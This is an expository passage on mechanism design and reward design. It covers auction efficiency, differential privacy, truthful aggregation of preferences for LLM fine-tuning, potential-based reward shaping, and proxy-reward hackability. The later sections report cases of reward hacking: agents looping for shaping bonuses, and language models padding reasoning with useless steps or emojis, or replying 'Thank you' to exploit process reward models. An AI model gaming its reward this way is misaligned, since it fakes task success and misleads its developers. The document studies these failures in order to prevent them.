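The author expects 1.2 acceptances either way, so the change doesn't create a reason to lie, though it could for an author who cared especially about the weaker paper. Shan and colleagues also show that a rule under which the author only ranks the papers is not truthful. In their example, an author with one good and one worthless paper expects 0.782 acceptances from the honest ranking and 0.832 from the reverse.

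### An efficiency guarantee for many auctions

Syrgkanis and Tardos look for a guarantee that still holds when different people run the auctions. They drop the requirement that bidders be honest and ask how much total value the participants get in equilibrium. This total, called *welfare*, equals the bidders' utilities plus the sellers' revenue, because payments only move money between them.

Their central definition concerns what bidders could gain by changing their bids. Take any set of values and any current bids. Each bidder considers switching to another bid while everyone else's stays the same. A mechanism is *(λ, μ)-smooth* if there are always switches for which

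total utility from switching ≥ λ × best possible welfare − μ × current revenue.

The left side is the sum of what each bidder would get if they alone changed their bid. The new bid may be random and may depend on everyone's values and the bidder's own current bid, but not on the other bidders' current bids.

A first-price auction, in which the winner pays their own bid, satisfies this definition. Suppose the highest-value bidder values the object at 10 and the highest current bid is p. Now suppose this bidder switches to 5 and everyone else switches to 0. If p is below 5, the highest-value bidder wins and gains 10 − 5 = 5. Otherwise, this bidder gains at least 0. The gain is at least 5 − p in both cases, so the auction is (1/2, 1)-smooth.

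Syrgkanis and Tardos improve the constant by using a random bid. A bidder with value v chooses a bid x between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v, with probability density 1/(v − x). Winning with a bid of x gains v − x, and this gain times the density is 1, so the expected gain equals the length of the range of winning bids. That length is at least (1 − 1/e)v − p, which raises λ to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

The welfare bound follows in a few steps. In equilibrium, no bidder gains by switching, so the bidders' current utilities add up to at least λ × OPT − μ × R, where OPT is the best possible welfare and R is the revenue. Adding R to both sides gives

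welfare ≥ λ × OPT + (1 − μ) × R.

If μ is at most 1, the last term is not negative, and welfare is at least λ × OPT. If μ is above 1, we use the fact that bidders can stay out of the auction, so they never pay more in total than they receive in value. R is therefore at most the welfare, and welfare is at least (λ/μ) × OPT. In both cases, equilibrium welfare is at least λ/max(1, μ) of the best possible. A first-price auction therefore achieves at least 63%.

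The bound also covers bidders who adjust their bids with certain learning algorithms, and bidders who don't know one another's values, if those values are independent.

#### Simultaneous and sequential auctions

If every mechanism is (λ, μ)-smooth, running them simultaneously gives a (λ, μ)-smooth mechanism, as long as the items do not complement one another. More precisely, each bidder must have a set of price lists, each assigning every item a fixed value, such that the bidder's value for any bundle is the highest total any list gives it. A bidder who needs only one of two items, and values either at 10, meets this condition with one list that values the first item at 10 and the second at 0, and another that does the reverse. A shoe buyer who values a pair at 10 and a single shoe at 0 does not meet it, because any list that values the pair at 10 must give at least one shoe a positive value.

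For each bidder, the proof chooses the list that gives the full value of the bundle they would receive in the best allocation. It then treats each value on that list as the bidder's value in a separate auction. Smoothness gives an inequality for each auction, and adding these inequalities gives the one for the whole market. A bidder's actual value for a bundle is never below any list's total for that bundle, so the gain from switching can't be smaller than the proof assumes.

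In the example with two identical items, suppose both auctions are first-price and each rival values one item at 6. The best allocation gives one item to the main bidder and the other to a rival, for a welfare of 16. Every equilibrium then has a welfare of at least 0.63 × 16, or about 10.1.

For auctions held one after another, the theorem gives a weaker bound and needs a stronger assumption, that each bidder's value equals the value of the best single thing they win. The combined mechanism is then (λ, μ + 1)-smooth, which gives first-price auctions a bound of about 32%. The extra 1 accounts for what a bidder paid in earlier auctions before switching. The bound holds no matter what bidders learn between auctions.

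Second-price auctions are not smooth, even though honest bidding is best in each one alone. Suppose Alice values an object at 10 and Bob values it at 1. If Bob bids 20 and Alice bids 0, Bob wins and pays nothing. Alice would have to pay 20 to beat him, so neither can gain by changing their bid. Welfare is 1 instead of 10, and a higher value for Alice would make the gap larger. Syrgkanis and Tardos prove a bound that still holds when auctions are combined by assuming that nobody bids above their value. That assumption is mild in a single auction, where overbidding never helps, but a bidder in several auctions may have strategic reasons to break it, as the shoe buyer does by bidding for each shoe.

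### Privacy as approximate truthfulness

A designer can also discourage lying by limiting each person's influence. An algorithm is *ε-differentially private* if changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any set of outcomes by at most e^ε, which is about 1 + ε when ε is small. In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, McSherry and Talwar observed that people with little effect on the outcome have little reason to lie.

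*Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions* (Roth, 2014) gives a short proof that a person whose utility is always between 0 and 1 gains at most ε by lying to an ε-differentially private mechanism. Suppose lying gives them an expected utility of U. Switching to the truth can reduce the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so honesty gives them at least e^(−ε) × U. This is at least (1 − ε)U, which is at least U − ε.

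McSherry and Talwar's *exponential mechanism* is a general way to build private rules. It scores every possible outcome and chooses one at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the score. Suppose 60 people vote for option A and 40 for option B, the score is the number of votes, and ε is 0.1. The mechanism chooses A with probability 73%. If one person switches from B to A, the probability rises to 75%.

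Private mechanisms are easy to combine because their ε values add. If one person's report can change the probabilities of one mechanism's outcomes by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and those of another's by at most e^ε₂, it can change the probability of any pair of outcomes by a factor of at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). With twenty mechanisms at ε = 0.01 each, someone whose overall utility is between 0 and 1 can gain at most 0.2 in total by lying.

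Unlike the result for parallel auctions, this guarantee holds even if the value of one outcome depends on the others, because the proof works for any utility function in that range. The sum is a safe upper limit on the privacy loss, but it can overstate the loss when there are many mechanisms. In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015) determine how much overall privacy can decline when mechanisms are combined.

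The guarantee extends to groups in the same way. If four people coordinate their lies, they can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(4ε).

Roth raises the objection that if no report makes much difference, every report is nearly optimal, so people have little reason to tell the truth. One answer is to use a private mechanism for only part of the decision. Suppose a company sells copies of a program to people who value it at between 0 and 1. It uses the exponential mechanism to choose a price from all the reported values, then sells a copy to everyone who reported at least that price. Lying can barely change the price. For any given price, a buyer who understates their value may miss a copy worth more to them than the price, and one who overstates it may have to buy a copy worth less.

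With a million buyers and ε = 0.01, Roth's bound implies that, with 99% probability, the revenue is within about 3,700 of the revenue from the best single price. If the buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best single price yields 250,000, so the loss is at most about 1.5%.

A lottery can also make honesty strictly best. Suppose an agent can gain at most 0.01 by lying under a private mechanism but loses at least 0.5 by lying under some strictly truthful rule. If the designer uses the strict rule a little more than 2% of the time, the expected loss from lying exceeds the possible gain. This works even if the strict rule makes poor decisions, since the designer rarely has to use it.

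### When people supply the rewards

The people who supply the rewards being added together sometimes want to influence the result. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that trains one language model for several groups, such as the departments of a firm. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The company then trains the model to maximize the sum of the groups' expected rewards, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

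The company adds up the groups' reports to choose a model, and each group cares only about its own reward from that model. The addition rule doesn't apply because it requires each group's own payoff to be a sum of truthful payoffs. A group can exaggerate its report to pull the result towards what it wants, as a person can when a thermostat is set to the average of everyone's requests.

Suppose the original model gives responses A and B with equal probability. One group scores them 1 and 0.5, and an equally large group scores them 0.5 and 1. If both groups are honest, the totals are equal, the model doesn't change, and each group gets an average reward of 0.75. If the first group instead reports 0 for B, the totals become 1.5 and 1. With a standard Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty of weight 1, the model now gives A 62% of the time, and the first group's true average reward rises to 0.81.

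Sun and colleagues prove that a group can always gain from this kind of exaggeration if it gives every response a positive score and doesn't score them all equally. It only has to report a lower score for its least favourite response, whatever the others report. A group whose lowest score is already zero needs a more complicated lie, but the researchers show that one usually exists.

#### Charging for influence

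Their solution extends VCG payments. Each group pays the amount by which its participation reduces the total for everyone else, where that total includes the penalty for changing the model. In the example, the payments are:

| First group's report | Its true reward | Its payment | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.750 | 0.031 | 0.719 |
| Score of 0 for B | 0.811 | 0.122 | 0.689 |

With this payment, the group's net result equals the true total for everyone minus an amount the group can't influence. The group therefore wants the company to maximize the true total, and an honest report makes the company do so. The group also has no reason to exaggerate its size.

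For common penalties, any other truthful payment can differ from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If the company's estimate of each score is off by at most ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model.

Sun and colleagues tested the payments with Llama-2 7B. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones; in another, the groups cared about the quality and the faithfulness of summaries. The simulated groups could overstate their size or subtract part of the other group's reward from their own. Groups gained from both strategies when there were no payments, but honesty gave the best net result once the payments applied. Sun and colleagues tested only two groups and two simple ways of lying, and they chose among blends of already trained models instead of training a new one for each report.

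Calculating exact payments takes a lot of compute, because the company has to work out what model it would have trained without each group. Ten groups would require ten extra training runs. Stopping those runs early keeps the incentives intact, but the company may then have to pay some groups. Comparing the final model with checkpoints saved during its own training needs no extra runs, but the checkpoints depend on each group's report, so the mechanism is no longer exactly truthful. The payments also require an objective that is a sum, so they don't work for a company that maximizes the reward of the worst-off group.

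When people give feedback repeatedly, a mechanism can reward honesty partly with future influence instead of money. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) looks for a weighting rule that gives honest workers more long-term influence or pay than dishonest ones, while the platform's average error shrinks to zero over time.

### Feedback without payments

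People who label data for language models usually don't pay for influence. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate a reward function from each labeller's comparisons and then maximize the sum of these functions.

In one of their examples, actions have two features, with values (0.5, 0.5) for action a and (0.75, 0) for action b. One labeller cares only about the first feature and another only about the second. With honest feedback, the total reward is 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so the method chooses a, and the first labeller gets 0.5. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the reported total for a falls to 0.5 while the total for b stays at 0.75. The method then chooses b, and the first labeller gets 0.75. A similar lie works against a method that maximizes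 the smallest reward instead of the sum.

One labeller can do much more damage by pretending to value an irrelevant feature. Suppose nine labellers together get a reward of almost 1 from action a and nothing from b. A tenth gets 0.01 from b and nothing from a. Action b also has a lot of a feature that nobody values. If the tenth labeller claims to value that feature strongly, the reported total for b can slightly exceed the total for a. The method then chooses b, and the true total falls from almost 1 to 0.01. The damage is this large because the method lets labellers report strong preferences, while the nine honest labellers each have weak ones.

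#### What truthful methods must give up

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any truthful method without payments can end up with only 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of labellers. They derive this from voting theory, including Gibbard's work, but a shorter argument gives the same limit.

Suppose k labellers each care slightly about one response, and each favours a different one. The probabilities of the responses can't add up to more than 1, so at least one labeller's favourite has a probability of at most 1/k. Now suppose that labeller cared a thousand times as much about the same response. A truthful method can't raise its probability, because then a labeller who cared only slightly would gain by pretending to care more. The best model would now give this response every time, but the truthful method still gives it at most 1/k of the time.

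A truthful method without payments therefore can't account for how strongly one person feels about a single response. Sun and colleagues' mechanism avoids this limit because claiming a strong preference costs money.

If rewards are never negative, picking one of k labellers at random and giving their favourite response achieves, on average, at least 1/k of the highest possible total reward. This is because each labeller has a 1/k chance of being picked, and their favourite response is worth at least as much to them as the response that is best for the group. No truthful method can guarantee a larger share.

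#### Using the median

The limit applies to the worst case, and extra assumptions can rule that case out. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that takes the median of the labellers' estimated preferences for each feature. If three labellers value a feature at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the median is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 if the third labeller claims 10. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across all medians consistent with the data, which is why the researchers call it pessimistic.

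The method must be able to vary each feature independently. The best policy then depends only on the sign of each feature's median, so the labellers are in effect voting separately on each feature. The example with actions a and b violates this assumption, because more of one feature there means less of the other.

The median method is truthful when the reported preferences are known exactly. With limited data, estimation errors can create small incentives to lie. If there are d features and each labeller makes n comparisons, the possible gain from lying is proportional to √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The comparisons must also cover the full range of behaviour that false reports could produce, whereas the usual guarantees require data only about the best policy.

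The researchers also prove that the method approaches the best possible welfare as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. The proof treats the median preference as close to the average, which can fail when a minority cares much more than the majority. If two thirds of labellers value a feature at −0.1 and one third value it at 1, the median is −0.1 but the average is about 0.27, and adding more labellers doesn't close this gap.

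#### Pooling votes

Developers often pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward model, without estimating each labeller's preferences separately. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that this method can be truthful under fairly strict conditions. They assume that each person's utility is linear in a fixed set of features, that the training and deployment questions come from the same distribution, and that labellers always choose the answer they prefer.

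The pooled model then has the same average effect on each person's welfare as a lottery that picks a labeller at random for each question and gives the answer that labeller prefers. Since utilities are linear, one model can match the lottery's average result, exactly or as closely as the developer likes. Each labeller has one vote on each comparison and can't give it more weight by exaggerating.

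The last condition is less realistic than it may seem. Standard models of human feedback assume that people choose somewhat randomly, especially when they are nearly indifferent. Suppose a labeller slightly prefers an answer and would honestly choose it 60% of the time. They can gain influence by choosing it every time instead. If they supply 1% of the labels for that question, this raises the answer's pooled frequency by 0.4 percentage points.

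Truthfulness can also fail if the developer always uses the response with the highest pooled score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that standard training can implicitly score responses by *Borda count*, and that this can reward false rankings. Borda count gives a response one point for each response ranked below it on each ballot. Suppose two labellers rank four responses A, B, C, D, and three rank them B, A, C, D. B wins by 13 points to 12. If one of the first two labellers instead reports A, C, D, B, then B falls to 11 points and A wins.

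Truthful pooling can still treat minorities badly. Suppose nine people prefer one answer by 0.01 each, and a tenth prefers the other by 1. A randomly chosen labeller picks the majority's answer 90% of the time. Compared with a coin flip, this lowers total welfare by 0.364, whereas always giving the minority's answer would raise it by 0.455. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss from such lotteries, relative to a random choice, has no limit.

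Losses were smaller for real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, because this extreme pattern did not occur. Some of the 2,387 people in the language-model data were still worse off than with random answers, both under the truthful lottery and under the model that maximized total welfare.

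## Adding bonuses for intermediate steps

When a task gives a reward only at the end, an untrained agent may almost never receive it, so it has little to learn from. Designers therefore often add bonuses for progress along the way, which is called *reward shaping*. They usually want the agent to learn faster without changing which policy is best.

A progress bonus can easily change which behavior earns the most reward. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Klassen's 2016 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a small numerical example. Each move loses the agent 1 point, and reaching the goal earns it 100. If every forward move also earns a bonus of 3, moving one place forward and one place back earns 3 −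 1 − 1 = 1 point. The agent can repeat this forever, so it earns more by never reaching the goal.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. Moving from s to s′ then earns

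γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. In the bicycle example, which has no discounting (γ = 1), a forward move earns 3 and a backward move loses 3. Going forward and back now costs 2 points, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

Over a whole run from state s₀ to state s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so the bonus changes every policy's expected return by the same amount.

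Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potentials are 1 at the start, 4 at a halfway point and 0 at the end. An agent that passes through the halfway point gets a bonus of 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 and then one of −4, or −3.6 after discounting, for a total of −1. An agent that waits at the start for one step and then goes straight to the end gets discounted bonuses of −0.1 and −0.9, which also total −1.

This *potential-based shaping* preserves more than the best policy, because any change of policy that raises the total reward also raises the original reward by the same amount. Skalse and colleagues would call the total unhackable with respect to the original reward. The guarantee holds even if the potential is inaccurate. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses a language model's scores as the potential, so bad scores may slow learning but can't change which policy is best.

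### What happens at the end of a run

The end-state condition is easy to overlook. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, each step's bonus subtracts the potential that the previous step's bonus added. No later step subtracts the potential of the end state, so it stays in the total. Suppose one end state gives a reward of 1 and has a potential of 0, while another gives 0.5 and has a potential of 0.8. Without discounting, the total reward is now 1.3 for the worse end state and 1 for the better one.

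Setting the potential to zero at every ending can make agents fail more often during training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a line of lava through a single gap. One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to equal −1 at the start. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava raises this potential from −0.5 to 0, for a bonus of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole run, the bonuses for dying and for reaching the goal have the same discounted total, so dying is never the best policy. But in the first 500,000 training steps, 53% of runs ended in lava, compared with 23% without the bonus.

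Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested a bonus that rewards moves towards the goal but does not penalize moves away. Going back and forth between two squares forever earns about 2 points after discounting, while reaching the goal earns less than 1. The table shows success rates after training, each averaged over ten runs.

| Reward in training | Task with a wall | Task with lava |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 100% | 76% |
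| Potential from straight-line distance | 97% | 61% |
| Potential from shortest path | 98% | 93% |
| Straight-line bonus, no charge for moving away | 0% | 0% |

A potential-based bonus prevents agents from gaining extra reward by moving in loops, but whether it helps depends on the potential. A potential based on the shortest path leads the agent through the gap, while one based on the straight line often leads it into the lava. Even with the shortest-path potential, three of ten runs never learned the wall task when the agents could see less of the grid, although all ten runs without a bonus did. The cause is unknown.

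Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, adding the bonus has the same effect on learning as starting the agent's estimates of future reward at Φ instead of zero. A good potential therefore helps by giving the agent a good first guess of future reward.

### Other bonuses and sums of bonuses

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added bonus will change the best policy in some environment. The idea is that if a bonus isn't potential-based, some environment has two routes with the same start and end whose total bonuses differ by an amount D. If the route with the smaller bonus is better by D/2 under the original reward, adding the bonus makes the other route better.

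Other bonuses can also be safe when the designer knows more about the task, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Giving a milestone bonus only once stops an agent from collecting it in a loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the bonus can still change which route the agent prefers. For example, a one-time bonus of 3 points justifies a detour that loses 2 points.

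If two potential-based bonuses with potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂ use the same discount factor, their sum with weights w₁ and w₂ is the potential-based bonus for w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂. The guarantee therefore holds for the sum, provided that both potentials are zero at the end. The weights can be negative, unlike those on proper scores.

Changing a weight during a run can break the guarantee. Suppose there is no discounting, the potentials are 0, 4 and 0 at the start, halfway point and end, and the designer halves the weight after the first step. The agent gains 4 by reaching the halfway point but loses only 2 by leaving it, so it keeps 2 points for taking that route. Bahrpeyma describes Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko's 2012 solution, in which the designer changes the potential itself and uses the same value when the agent enters a state and when it leaves. The agent would then gain 2 by reaching the halfway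 point and lose 2 by leaving it.

### When small bonuses add up

Bonuses that aren't potential-based can matter when added together, even if each is too small to matter alone. Designers sometimes justify such a bonus by its small size, but that argument doesn't establish that the sum of the bonuses is also too small to matter.

Suppose the right policy earns 10 points and a wrong one earns 9. Two bonuses each give the wrong policy 0.6 and the right policy nothing. With either bonus alone, the wrong policy earns 9.6, so the right policy is still best. With both, the wrong policy earns 10.2 and beats the right one, so a developer who tested each bonus separately would miss the problem.

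More generally, let m be the right policy's lead over some wrong policy, and let dᵢ be the amount by which bonus i favours the wrong policy over the right one. The right policy stays ahead exactly when

w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ < m.

Every bonus that favours the wrong policy uses up part of the same margin, so the sum of the wᵢdᵢ must be less than m, not just each term. With a margin of 1, nine bonuses with wᵢdᵢ = 0.1 stay within the margin, but eleven exceed it. Potential-based bonuses have dᵢ = 0, so a designer can add any number of them without using up the margin.

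The proof by Boeken and colleagues that a small proper score won't distort an expert's advice also relies on a margin. In the earlier example the margin was 0.25, so the proof covered one score with a weight of 0.2. Two such scores could be worth up to 0.4 together, so the proof doesn't cover adding both.

### Rewarding partial progress on long tasks

In *Tev*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) rely on a margin when training language models on long computer tasks, such as rebuilding a database from damaged files. They know the correct state after each stage, so a program can score the model's progress from 0 to 1. An attempt earns 1 point if it passes the final check, plus 0.25 times its final progress score.

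Hu and colleagues start from potential-based shaping but deliberately drop the condition that the potential return to zero at the end. They train with GRPO, which compares each attempt with its group's average. With that condition in place, every attempt would get the same total bonus, and the comparison would cancel it. But without any bonus, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, which happens in 66% of groups of eight if each attempt has a 5% chance of success. Rewarding final progress lets training distinguish near misses from attempts that achieved nothing.

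A passing attempt earns 1.25 and a failing one earns at most 0.25, so any success beats any failure by at least 1. This guarantee doesn't extend to policies, which are ranked by average reward. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and makes no progress the rest of the time, while another never passes but always reaches 90% progress. The first averages 0.125 and the second averages 0.225. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such reversals can happen and derive a limit on when they do.

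After this training, a 27-billion-parameter model solved 28% of a set of computing and maths tasks within five attempts, 65% more than before. The new training tasks probably account for some of the gain.

### Adding up scores for reasoning steps

A *process reward model* scores each step of a language model's reasoning, usually by estimating whether the step is correct. The sum of these scores isn't potential-based. Every extra step with a positive score raises the total, even if it contributes nothing to the answer.

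In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5B model on maths problems, giving 5 points for a correct answer plus the sum of the scores for each step. Accuracy on the MATH test was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training for correctness alone. With the step scores added, it fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data. The model had learned to raise its reward by writing many short, useless steps, some of them just a word or an emoji.

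One of their remedies, *Delta*, rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score. In the total, every score except the first cancels, so padding no longer increases the reward. Delta reached 30.7% accuracy, or 31.4% when they also capped high step scores. It is still not strictly potential-based, because the model chooses its first step and can influence the remaining score. That score lies between 0 and 1, and a correct answer adds 5, so a better-looking first step could offset an accuracy loss of up to 20 percentage points.

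### Using the lowest score instead

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum of step scores with the minimum, so a response scores only as high as its worst step. Suppose a response has three planning steps that score 0.9 each and a wrong calculation that scores −0.8. The sum is 1.9, and another planning step with the same score raises it to 2.8. The minimum stays at −0.8 no matter how many such steps the model adds.

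They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 maths problems. With summed step scores, training collapsed at step 25, whether or not the reward also included correctness. By step 80, average accuracy on five maths tests was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. The table shows the best saved model from each of the more stable methods.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.3% |
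| Lowest step score only | 49.3% |
| Lowest step score, plus correctness on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

The combined reward's 5-point lead over correctness alone is less certain than it looks, because 4.5 of those points come from one test, AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The combination also did better with two other base models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

The minimum step score isn't potential-based either, since it doesn't cancel over a run. It is bounded, but extra steps can only lower it or leave it unchanged, which favors stopping early. With only step scores as the reward, the model began to exploit them at around step 270, writing replies such as "Thank you" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which scores each step without information about whether anything follows. Adding occasional correctness rewards prevented the exploitation.

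*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) found a similar failure when it trained a 1.7B model with Cheng and colleagues' process reward model and no correctness reward. Accuracy rose from 53.1% to 55.2% by step 20, then fell to zero by about step 40. *PRPO* (2026) instead criticizes taking the minimum because it discards most of the information in the other scores. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) compromises by using a sum that gives more weight to the weakest steps.

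Using the minimum step score also complicates adding several scorers together, because the order of the two operations can change which response wins. Suppose one scorer gives the two steps of response A scores of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Both scorers give every step of response B a score of 0.4. If the designer takes each scorer's minimum and then adds, A gets 0 and B gets 0.8, so B wins. If the designer adds the scores for each step and then takes the minimum, A gets 1 and B gets 0.8, so A wins.

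### Step rewards based on differences

Several recent methods reward the change in an estimate of progress, which resembles potential-based shaping, but some use only part of its form. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) uses the full form, adding these changes to a reward for success, and states the invariance theorem for it.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) also presents an invariance theorem, for a bonus based on the quality of a model's reasoning. But the differences in score between steps add up to the score of the finished response, which varies between responses. The end potential is therefore not zero, and the result of Ng and colleagues doesn't apply without a further argument, such as one based on a margin between correct and incorrect answers.

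*TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, checks whether a model could answer correctly before and after using a tool, and rewards the difference. If the whole response receives this bonus, a model can gain by reasoning badly before it uses the tool, because that makes the difference larger. The full potential-based sum would also include the changes before and after tool use, which would cancel the gain. The paper describes its use of the theorem as a soundness argument, not an end-to-end guarantee.

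*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) rewards each step for the change in the model's average accuracy. Most steps change it very little, so the method also gives them a reduced share of any large change soon afterwards. One improvement can then be rewarded several times, and the terms no longer cancel.

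## Can a sum be hacked when its parts cannot?

Potential-based shaping produces a total reward that is unhackable with respect to the original one, but most proxies have no such proof. Whether two rewards are hackable depends on which policies the agent can choose, so Skalse and colleagues define the term relative to a set of policies. Ties don't count as disagreements, so a proxy can be unhackable even if it gives the same score to policies that the true reward ranks differently. A pair of rewards is unhackable but uninteresting if one is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same return, or if the two are *equivalent*, meaning they rank all policies in the same order.

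The cleaning robot's rewards are three numbers, one each for the attic, bedroom and kitchen. If the true reward is [1, 1, 1], the proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable and [1, 0, 0] is hackable. A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be hackable. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, earns more proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen alone.

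### Random policies make almost every proxy hackable

In these examples, the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also choose at random, [1, 1, 0] is no longer safe. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under this proxy and 1 under the true reward. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.5, earns 0.5 under both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

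Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent or one of them is trivial. This result holds because expected return is linear in a policy's *visit counts*, the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the visit count.

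A policy's return is a linear function of its visit counts, so it rises fastest in one fixed direction. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises one return and lowers the other. A policy that takes every action with positive probability can change its visit counts slightly in any direction, so such a change is always available. For the robot, the visit counts are the three cleaning probabilities. If the attic's probability rises by 0.1 and the kitchen's falls by 0.2, the proxy [1, 1, 0] rises by 0.1 and the true reward falls by 0.1.

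Restricting the policies to a finite set helps. Skalse and colleagues prove that on such a set, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. They gradually turn the reward into one that reverses the order of some pair of policies, and the pair is tied just before the reversal. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, since those sets still leave room for small steps in every direction.

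*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement: the visit counts must not all lie on one line. Suppose the robot's only choice is whether to clean the attic with probability 0, ½ or 1. The visit counts of these three policies lie on one line, and every reward rises, falls or stays constant along it, so no proxy can score two of the policies equally and another two differently. The paper also derives the impossibility result for stochastic policies from a wider theory covering agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment.

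Hackability only means that a bad change of policy exists, and training may never make that change. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would rank that behaviour too low.

### Three results about adding proxies

If every proxy is unhackable with respect to the same true reward, then so is their weighted sum, for any non-negative weights that are not all zero. A change of policy that raises the sum must raise at least one proxy with a positive weight. Since that proxy is unhackable, the true reward cannot fall.

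For example, [1, 1, 0] and [0, 1, 1] are both unhackable with respect to [1, 1, 1] when the robot makes no random choices. With weights a and b, their sum is [a, a + b, b]. Whatever the weights, the bedroom is worth as much as the other two rooms together, so the sum never ranks it above them. The sum also improves on its parts, because each proxy gives its maximum reward to a robot that skips one of the rooms, but if both weights are positive, the sum gives its maximum only to a robot that cleans all three. Over all stochastic policies, the result adds almost nothing, because each non-trivial unhackable proxy must already rank policies exactly as the true reward does.

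The result fails if each proxy matches only its own part of the true reward. For example, the true reward [1, 1, 1] is the sum of [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 1]. The proxies [3, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 1] rank policies exactly as their respective parts do, so neither is hackable with respect to its part. But the sum of the proxies is [3, 1, 1], which ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms together, 3 to 2. The true reward reverses that ranking, giving the attic 1 and the other two rooms 2.

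The problem is scale. Multiplying a reward by 3 doesn't change how it ranks policies, so a check of the ranking cannot detect it, but it changes how much the reward counts in a sum. If the designer gives the first proxy a weight w, the sum is [3w, 1, 1]. This is unhackable for any w up to 2/3 if the robot makes no random choices. If the robot can choose at random, the sum is unhackable only when w is exactly 1/3. A designer who splits a goal into parts therefore needs to know each proxy's scale as well as how it ranks policies.

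Hackable proxies can also add up to a perfect reward. Each of [1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1] is hackable with respect to the true reward [1, 1, 1], because it ranks one room above the other two together. With equal weights, their sum is proportional to the true reward, yet a designer who rejected every hackable part would reject all three. With unequal weights and no random choices, the sum is hackable exactly when one weight exceeds the other two combined.

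Averaging can also lose information in the separate rewards. Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1], and two imperfect sources report it as [9, 1, 1] and [1, 5, 1]. Their average is [5, 3, 1], which still ranks the attic above the other two rooms. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that when sources conflict, the agent should treat as possible every combination that takes each feature's value from one source or the other. Here the four combinations include the true reward, [1, 1, 1], which neither source reported. An agent that considers all four can ask its owner about the attic and bedroom before it acts.

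### Correlated proxies

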